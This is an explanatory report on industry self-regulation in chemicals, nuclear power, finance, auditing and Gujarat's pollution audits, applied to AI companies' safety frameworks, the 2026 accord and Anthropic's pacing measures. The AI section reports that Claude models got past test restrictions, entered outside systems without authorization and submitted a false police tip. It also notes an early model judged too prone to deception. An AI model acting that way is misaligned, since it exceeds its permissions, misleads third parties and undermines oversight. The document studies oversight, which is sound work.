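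This is stronger evidence that the program did not help than that it did harm. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant, largely because few companies joined or left during those years. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than nonmembers did, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have done some good outside its membership by drawing activists' and the public's attention to companies that had not joined.

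Two economists later studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, adjusting for the kinds of company that choose to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to similar plants. But they found that membership reduced accidents by about 3 a year per 100 plants using one method and 0.7 using another. Membership may affect pollution and accidents differently because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while much of the harm from emissions falls on other people.

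From 2005 the association required members to obtain third-party certification. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. Studies of the new requirement are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed a small benefit. But an auditor can confirm that a company has a waste-reduction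 program without learning whether its waste is going down.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports nearly 1,200 member facilities under third-party audit and a 6 percent fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017. The fall alone doesn't show that the program reduced emissions, because emissions also fell in the 1990s among companies that never joined.

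### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

On March 28, 1979, part of the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to obeying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. The industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979.

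The utilities that run US nuclear plants pay for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and their executives make up its board. Around 2010, a typical inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site and then took another week or two to write up and review its findings. INPO inspected each site every two years. Visiting experts took useful ideas back to their own plants, and INPO shared lessons with the rest of the industry without naming the plant they came from.

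The plant's chief executive receives the criticism in person, according to 2010 testimony by INPO's president, Jim Ellis, reported in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at INPO's annual conference for senior executives, where chief executives see a ranking of the companies from best to worst. A poor rating can also cost a plant money, because the industry's collective insurer considers it when setting the plant's premium. INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but the blogger Jack Devanney writes that a plant outside it would find insurance nearly impossible to get. Utilities also have reason to watch one another, because federal law makes them share the cost of a major accident at any plant.

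Ellis testified that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay starting them until they had fixed specific safety problems. King and Lenox report that INPO had also twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on well over 100 interviews to describe how INPO transformed an industry whose safety practices had been appalling. The title refers to the belief among nuclear executives that an accident at one company's plant would hurt every company in the industry. Drawing on Rees, King and Lenox list some advantages INPO had over Responsible Care. It dealt with fewer companies, and government regulation limited competition among them. The NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", also stood behind it.

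Ellis's figures show large gains. In the 1980s a typical American reactor produced about 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced in a year, and by 2010 about 91 percent. Automatic shutdowns fell from around seven a year per reactor to none at the average plant, and workers' routine exposure to radiation fell by a factor of six. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to these gains, because it inspected all US plants, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC was also changing its requirements after Three Mile Island. The utilities also had a financial reason to improve even without inspections, since a reactor that rarely shuts down sells more electricity.

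*Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* (Blandford and May, 2012) examined how the nuclear industry worldwide responded to accidents. It found that companies more often adopted changes that also made plants more efficient, such as better operating procedures, than changes that had immediate costs and protected against an uncertain disaster, such as flood defenses. Good operating figures are therefore only partial evidence about the risk of a rare, severe accident.

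INPO keeps its plant ratings private. Blandford and May consider this a good balance because results on operating procedures are public, but outsiders can't judge whether the ratings are too generous. INPO's inspections also have limits. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years despite visits from INPO and NRC inspectors.

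Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, thinks INPO's experienced plant operators found the real problems while the agency's staff did paperwork. Blandford and May argue that an independent regulator with real power and technical skill is necessary for safety, though not sufficient. The American record cannot settle the disagreement because INPO has always operated alongside the NRC.

### Finance: banks that measured their own risk

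In the early 2000s, no US agency had clear authority over the largest investment banks as whole groups. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated only parts of them, mainly the brokerage businesses. In 2004 the SEC offered to let a bank use its own computer models to calculate how much capital its brokerage needed as a cushion against losses, if the bank volunteered for supervision of the whole group. All five big independent investment banks joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

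The SEC set the program's terms, but the banks assessed their own risks and could leave at any time. Bear Stearns was meeting the program's capital requirement when it nearly failed in March 2008 and had to sell itself to JPMorgan Chase. The SEC's inspector general reported that September that SEC staff had noticed warning signs at Bear Stearns, including a heavy concentration in mortgage securities, but had not made the bank reduce the risk. The same month, Lehman went bankrupt, Merrill Lynch agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, then closed the program, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

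Cox blamed its voluntary nature in particular. That may be too simple, because Washington Mutual, a bank under compulsory federal supervision, failed in the same month. Bear Stearns is better evidence of a narrower problem, also seen in the 737 MAX case. A company can meet every requirement and still be in serious danger if the requirements depend on its own mistaken assumptions.

Credit rating agencies are outside firms that assess how likely a company or government is to repay its debts, and many countries' financial rules rely on their ratings. The borrower issuing a bond usually chooses the agency and pays its fee, so an agency with strict standards risks losing business to a more generous one. In the years before the 2008 crisis, agencies gave their top rating to many securities that were built from risky mortgages and later lost much of their value.

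*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarizes two papers suggesting that the fees affected ratings, though the agencies may also have been wrong about house prices, as many investors were. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, a type of complex security. The team that monitored existing ratings made more accurate judgments than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the size of the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one agency paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, but each compared two judgments of the same thing, so differences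 among the borrowers can't easily explain the results.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies requiring issuers to pay up front. That made it harder for issuers to withhold the fee until an agency offered a good rating, but they could still choose the agency.

### Auditing: what changed after Enron

Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen could have lost both if its auditors upset Enron.

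The accounting profession largely regulated itself at the time. Its association wrote the auditing standards, and every three years each large firm underwent peer review by another firm. Deloitte & Touche reviewed Andersen and gave it a clean report within about a month of Enron's bankruptcy. INPO's inspectors are also peers, but they work for a permanent body that compares all the nuclear plants and reports to their chief executives. An accounting firm reviewing a rival had no such body above it and could expect another rival to review it in turn.

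In June 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then the firm had lost its clients and most of its staff. Congress also passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which replaced self-regulation with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board is a private nonprofit corporation under the SEC's supervision, and public companies pay for most of it through compulsory fees. It decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work, investigates them and can fine them.

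The act also limited the other services that a firm could sell to a company it audited. Companies still hired and paid their own auditors, although a committee of the board now did this instead of managers. Three former SEC chairmen had testified in favor of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. They had run an experiment to test the effects of such a change.

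### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat is an industrial state in western India with some of the country's most polluted rivers. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

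The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants under the existing system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

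Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned them at random to two groups. For two years, 240 plants carried on as before. The other 233 came under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool and not from the plant. It was a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
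- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days later, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these repeat measurements. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

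Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of the plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare those auditors' reports with independent readings. The legal limit for dust and soot from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the limit and that 73 percent were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the repeat measurements, only 19 percent of readings were in that range, and 59 percent were over the limit.

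The auditors' readings clustered under the limit, but the repeat measurements did not. Both would have clustered there if plants had cleaned up just enough to pass, or if a captured regulator had set the limit where plants could barely meet it. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed compliance.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report compliance falsely. They were still not fully honest, as 39 percent of their chimney readings fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the repeat measurements. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

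Plants under the new audits also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was lower than that of plants under the old system by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit that allows pollutants measured on different scales to be combined. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to be statistically significant. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

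The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The regulator's records suggest that these plants responded most because they had the most to fear from better information. When inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in more than 70 percent of cases. It did so in fewer than 10 percent of cases for plants less than 50 percent over the limit.

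Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They introduced the first three changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. About 30 percent of plants in both groups filed no audit at all in a typical year, so the reform improved the reports without getting more plants to submit them. Two years may also be too short to show whether auditors and the people checking them would eventually collude.

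### What separates success from failure

These arrangements differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to credit any one feature with the result.

| Case | Who set the rule | Who checked | Who paid the checker | Consequence for violators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before 2005 | Trade association | Each company | The company itself | Gentle pressure | Members cut pollution no faster than others; accidents may have fallen |
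| INPO | Industry institute | Staff and peers from other plants | All utilities jointly | Low ranking, dearer insurance, referral to the NRC | Large operating gains, with no comparison group |
| Investment-bank program | SEC | The banks, with SEC review | The banks and the SEC | Little, and banks could leave | Collapse in 2008 |
| Credit ratings | Rating agencies | Rating agencies | The issuer | A worse rating, unless another agency was kinder | Signs of bias where more fees were at stake |
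| Company audits, before 2002 | Accounting profession | An audit firm, with peer review by a rival | The audited company | Sanctions by the profession, lawsuits or SEC action | Enron and similar scandals |
| Gujarat, old system | Government | An auditor the plant chose | The plant | Fines or closure, if the regulator learned of it | 29 percent of readings falsely compliant |
| Gujarat, new system | Government | A randomly assigned auditor, with repeat checks | A central pool | The same | False reports down about 80 percent, and less pollution |

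A shared reputation seems to explain why industries start policing themselves. Nash observes that American trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public already distrusted or considered unsafe. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that failures of self-regulation often harm the whole industry, not just the company at fault. But a shared reputation is weak evidence that a program will work. Chemical companies shared a badly damaged reputation, but their industry's program did not make members reduce pollution faster. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a reputation by influencing public perceptions instead of addressing the problem.

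The power to expel a member matters only if companies expect the association to use it and would lose something by leaving. Responsible Care formally had this power. A company that left INPO could have trouble insuring its reactors, while in the SEC's program the banks could threaten to leave. Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, suggests that voluntary compliance by most companies may depend on forcing the few that would otherwise take advantage of them to comply. This is plausible, but it is supported mainly by theory and by comparisons of programs that differ in many other ways.

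The evidence that a credible public regulator helps is somewhat better. INPO could turn to the NRC, and in Gujarat the plants that cut pollution were those most likely to face severe penalties. The Gujarat pattern comes from a randomized trial, although the researchers did not vary the penalties. Having a regulator is not enough, however. The Environmental Protection Agency regulated chemical plants throughout the 1990s, but it enforced federal law, not the industry association's codes, and the SEC could not require an investment bank to stay under its supervision.

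Independent pay for auditors has the strongest evidence because it was part of the Gujarat reform, but the trial tested it together with random assignment and repeat checks. INPO, by contrast, gets all its money from the companies it inspects, but no plant can switch to a more lenient inspector. The source of the money may therefore matter less than whether a company can choose its inspector or punish it for unfavorable findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends rules to stop AI developers from shopping for a favorable auditor, as well as new ways of paying auditors.

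The Gujarat reform also had the advantage that auditors' readings could be checked. The law set numerical limits, and a second team could return to the same chimney and repeat the measurement. King and Lenox likewise relied on a federal database of emissions, and they warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Nobody had a comparable way to check Bear Stearns' estimate of its own risks before the housing market fell.

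## How AI companies police themselves and whether they keep their promises

Outsiders could check the auditors' readings in Gujarat, but few people outside an AI company can repeat its tests on an unreleased model. The company usually decides which dangers to look for, runs most of the tests itself and judges whether the results are good enough. It describes these steps in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

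### From threshold to release

To write a framework, a company picks the capabilities it considers most dangerous and sets a threshold for each. One common threshold is the ability to give someone with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. The company then lists the safeguards it will have ready before it releases a model that crosses a threshold. These may include filters that block questions about weapons, and tighter security for the *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it.

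Company staff test each new model against the thresholds. Executives compare the results with the framework and decide whether to release the model. The company then publishes a *system card*, a report on the tests and their results.

Anthropic went through these steps with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its tests did not settle whether the model had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so the company released it with the stricter safeguards that its framework reserved for that case. Anthropic also chose to disclose in the system card that Apollo Research, an outside testing organization, had advised against releasing an early version because it was too prone to deception. Anthropic judged that it had largely fixed the problem by the time of release.

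| Step | Who acts | What outsiders can see | Who can change the rule or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the framework | Company leaders | The published text | The company |
| Testing the model | Company staff, sometimes with invited testers | Little before release | The company, which chooses the tests and the testers |
| Deciding on release | Executives | The decision, but seldom the discussion behind it | Executives |
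| Reporting | Company staff | Whatever the system card includes | The company |

Companies' self-policing is now slightly more open to outside scrutiny. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But each company still decides what its framework requires, so it can rewrite a promise that has become inconvenient. A June 2026 federal executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Amodei says Anthropic has also begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's.

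### Promises to governments, 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to have outside experts help test models before release, to protect model weights and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

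At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made more specific promises. Each said it would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and explain at what point it would consider a risk intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that point, it would not develop or release the model. Four more companies signed later. No government could punish a company for breaking either set of promises.

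### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI took part. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both joined in 2023, are not among the six. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

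1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should ensure that its models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

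*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the industry's leaders had drafted the principles themselves. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other because their businesses were at stake if something went wrong. Nuclear executives had much the same reason to support INPO, but INPO is also backed by inspections and insurance premiums. The AI companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which is a much weaker form of peer pressure.

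The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, responded that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies could reduce the risks. But Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and according to its text, governments may eventually turn the measures into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute considered the accord in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, though it left other questions about governing these models open.

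Trump soon named four officials to lead a task force on the subject, the Super Intelligence Force. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In mid-October it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

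The accord set no deadlines, but on December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee.

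The dates make it easier to catch a company that does nothing, but they help less in judging one that does the work badly, because most of them only mark when a task must begin. A company could meet the December 31 deadline by hiring an auditor that day, since the audit itself has no deadline. The company also hires its own auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the reform.

### How outsiders have graded the companies

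*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies had disclosed publicly, so a company could guard its model weights well, say nothing about how, and get a zero. The low security score therefore doesn't reliably show that the models could be stolen, but it is good evidence that outsiders couldn't tell whether most companies had kept the promise, since the commitments didn't require them to disclose what they had done.

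The Seoul promises are easier to check, at least against what companies have published. Of the 20 companies that signed, 12 had published a safety framework by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded those 12 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. Few companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or said what capability would make them pause development, even though the Seoul text called for thresholds. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52 percent.

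The standard was demanding, and the researchers work for SaferAI, an organization that promotes stricter risk management. An aircraft maker can use decades of records to estimate how often a part will fail, but no AI company has such records for its newest model. That may excuse the lack of precise numbers, but a company does not need those records to say what would make it stop.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has a panel of experts grade companies on their conduct as well as their documents. Its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies, including Meta and xAI, a D or lower. No company scored above a D on its plans for controlling AI that is smarter than people. The grades depend heavily on what the panel considers adequate. The gap between the top three companies and the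 rest is more informative because the same reviewers applied the same standard to all of them.

### When companies miss or rewrite their own terms

Some documented lapses are small. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days later than its framework required, and said the delay had posed little risk. Other companies published safety documents late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report about three weeks later, saying the earlier release had been experimental. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model. xAI had promised a final framework by May 10, 2025, and published it in August.

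Google's and OpenAI's explanations both relied on a definition. A company that promises to report on every frontier model at release can still decide which models are frontier models and what counts as a release, and millions of people may already be using the product when it decides.

Rewriting a framework can matter more than missing one of its deadlines. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the rival. A company can reasonably decline to hold back alone when its restraint would make nobody safer. But OpenAI itself would judge whether the conditions applied, and it would do so while losing ground to a competitor.

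Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise in its 2023 framework to stop training more powerful models if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. The new version said Anthropic would delay development if it both considered itself the leader in the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping while competitors carried on would not help anyone. The company also said that tests had proved a poor way to show whether a model was safe or dangerous, and that governments had not passed the rules it had expected. In return, it promised to publish regular reports on risk, with outside review of some of them.

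The change was at least open, and the reports gave outsiders more to read. But a fixed threshold lets outsiders identify when a company should have stopped. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, warned in the same article that without such a threshold, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

Amodei argues that voluntary practices should nevertheless improve through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The spread of safety frameworks from one company to twelve in about two years fits this account, although the Seoul deadline also pushed companies to write them. In the revisions of 2025 and 2026, companies also responded to their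 rivals, but treated a competitor's conduct as a reason to promise less.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

By September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without authorization, according to Mascellino. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. On October 9, ten days after signing the accord, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

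In one case, from July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. According to reports in *Fortune* and *The Business Times*, Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

The case is a fair test of self-reporting because the incident did little harm but was quite embarrassing. Anthropic did well to admit the problem, since a tip marked as spam would probably never have come to light otherwise, and it also changed its practice. But it took two months to notice what the model had done and tell the police, which was too slow. Slow reporting means the company knew and waited, while slow detection means it was not watching its models closely enough, which is more worrying for anyone relying on the first layer of the accord.

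No rule seems to have required anything faster. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but its definition of such an incident centers on deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so a false tip that misled nobody would probably not qualify.

The number of incidents a company reports is also a poor guide to how its models behave, because a company that searches its logs carefully will find more to report than one that doesn't. Companies' disclosures can also be incomplete. OpenAI had disclosed a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, but the public learned about staff warnings from *The New York Times*. On the day of the accord, the newspaper reported from internal emails that OpenAI's staff had raised concerns about model security months earlier and that the company had ignored them, according to Duball.

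### Anthropic's self-imposed delays

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that spending more on safety was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On November 30, he proposed legislation and announced three steps Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law.

The first was Anthropic's decision to put off *pretraining* its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

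Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It was under internal pressure to do so. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believed their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. A release pause protects the public from misuse of a model but does less to reduce the risks of using it inside the company, where it can help build its successor.

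The third measure is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to make AI more capable. The aim is to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help to build better models at an increasing pace. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. The shorter period is understandable, because a company that waits alone falls behind, while a legal wait would hold back its American rivals equally. But a serious problem might take more than 14 days to find; the false police tip, for example, took two months.

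The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. The delay holds up a single training run, while Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors are free to carry on. The estimate is compatible with Amodei's description of six weeks as substantial, because he was describing Anthropic's place in the race. The exact number of days deserves little weight, since it comes from a model of how AI research speeds up that nobody can test in advance. But even if the estimate were ten times too low, the delay would postpone those capabilities by less than a month.

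Lifland, from the group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Amodei's essay was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which the United States could not manage without an agreement with China because its lead is much shorter than that. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. On either view, a six-week delay at one company can do little by itself except give that company time to fix particular faults and show others that a delay is possible.

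Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report that Parekh cites. The rise is weak evidence of the eventual cost, since the price also reflected whatever else investors had learned that day.

Anthropic held back in November even though in February it had given up its promise to stop. A company can therefore be more cautious than its written policy requires, but outsiders had no way to require that caution. Amodei describes the new measures as first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". Until Anthropic writes them into its framework, California's requirement that a company follow its own framework probably does not cover them, and Anthropic can shorten the 14 days or resume releases whenever it chooses.

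## Who should check AI models and how far the Boeing comparison holds

Nobody could have required Anthropic's six-week delay, but in June 2026 the company proposed a law that would let a government stop a release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. He wanted AI regulation to follow agencies like the FAA and include the power to block or reverse the release of a model that does not meet high safety standards.

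The law proposed in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could make the first three worse. They would also have to publish summaries of the results and, every six months, a report on their overall risks. Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would have to engage an outside evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the developer's most capable models and publish a review saying whether it disagreed.

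Under the options Anthropic presents, a government agency could step in if documents were missing or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also step in if the developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also presents possible limits on these powers, including one that would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

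With that limit, the agency would be much weaker than the FAA, whose engineers can refuse to approve a design before it carries passengers. The proposal still goes further than one OpenAI published eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a release.

Amodei leaves open who would evaluate AI models. It could be a government agency similar to the FAA, or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.

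### The comparison as an argument

People draw opposite lessons from aviation. Amodei treats the FAA as a model to follow. An August 2026 article in Fortune likewise observes that if Boeing found a structural problem during testing, it would not decide alone whether the plane was ready to fly, whereas AI companies both build the models and decide "what counts as passing". Critics of self-regulation cite the same system as a warning because of the 737 MAX.

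The warning drawn from Boeing rests on four premises: the maker knows more about the product than the regulator does, the people who check the product depend on the maker, quick approval helps the maker meet its schedule, and the maker is so important to the nation that the government hesitates to stop it. If all four are true, the checks will tend to favor the maker, so the maker's own people should not make the final decision on safety.

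The gap in knowledge is probably wider in AI. The FAA had the legal power to examine Boeing's designs, even if it often did not know what to ask for, while outside evaluators of AI models usually see only what the company agrees to show them. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that evaluators rarely, if ever, received a model's training data or access to its inner workings. They seldom had more than a few weeks and often had only days, compared with months for certification in aviation. But once a company releases a model, academics and customers can test it themselves, which almost nobody outside Boeing could do with MCAS. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have also found problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them.

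AI evaluators depend on the companies too, though mostly for access. They negotiate confidential contracts one at a time, and the developer can influence the timing and scope of the evaluation and what they may publish. An evaluator with unwelcome findings may worry about getting access to the next model. The Boeing comparison is less exact for the companies' own employees, because none of them makes official findings on the government's behalf. If anything, this makes the AI case worse, since Boeing's designees at least had a legal duty to represent the FAA.

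Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on AI companies' safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a model can launch on time. Boeing's designees reported much the same pressure, and Boeing's survey measured it, but there is no comparable figure for AI companies. Anthropic's delay in November shows that a company can sometimes resist the pressure, at least when its chief executive wants to.

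National importance is the weakest of the four premises. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) warned that countries might slow or forgo regulation to stay competitive, and Amodei now calls AI models tools of "global and national strategic consequence". But a government may also interfere more with a technology it considers strategic. In August, the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models. The United States has several frontier AI developers but only one maker of large airliners, Boeing, so officials can hold back one AI developer without giving up the technology.

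### An early use of the Boeing case

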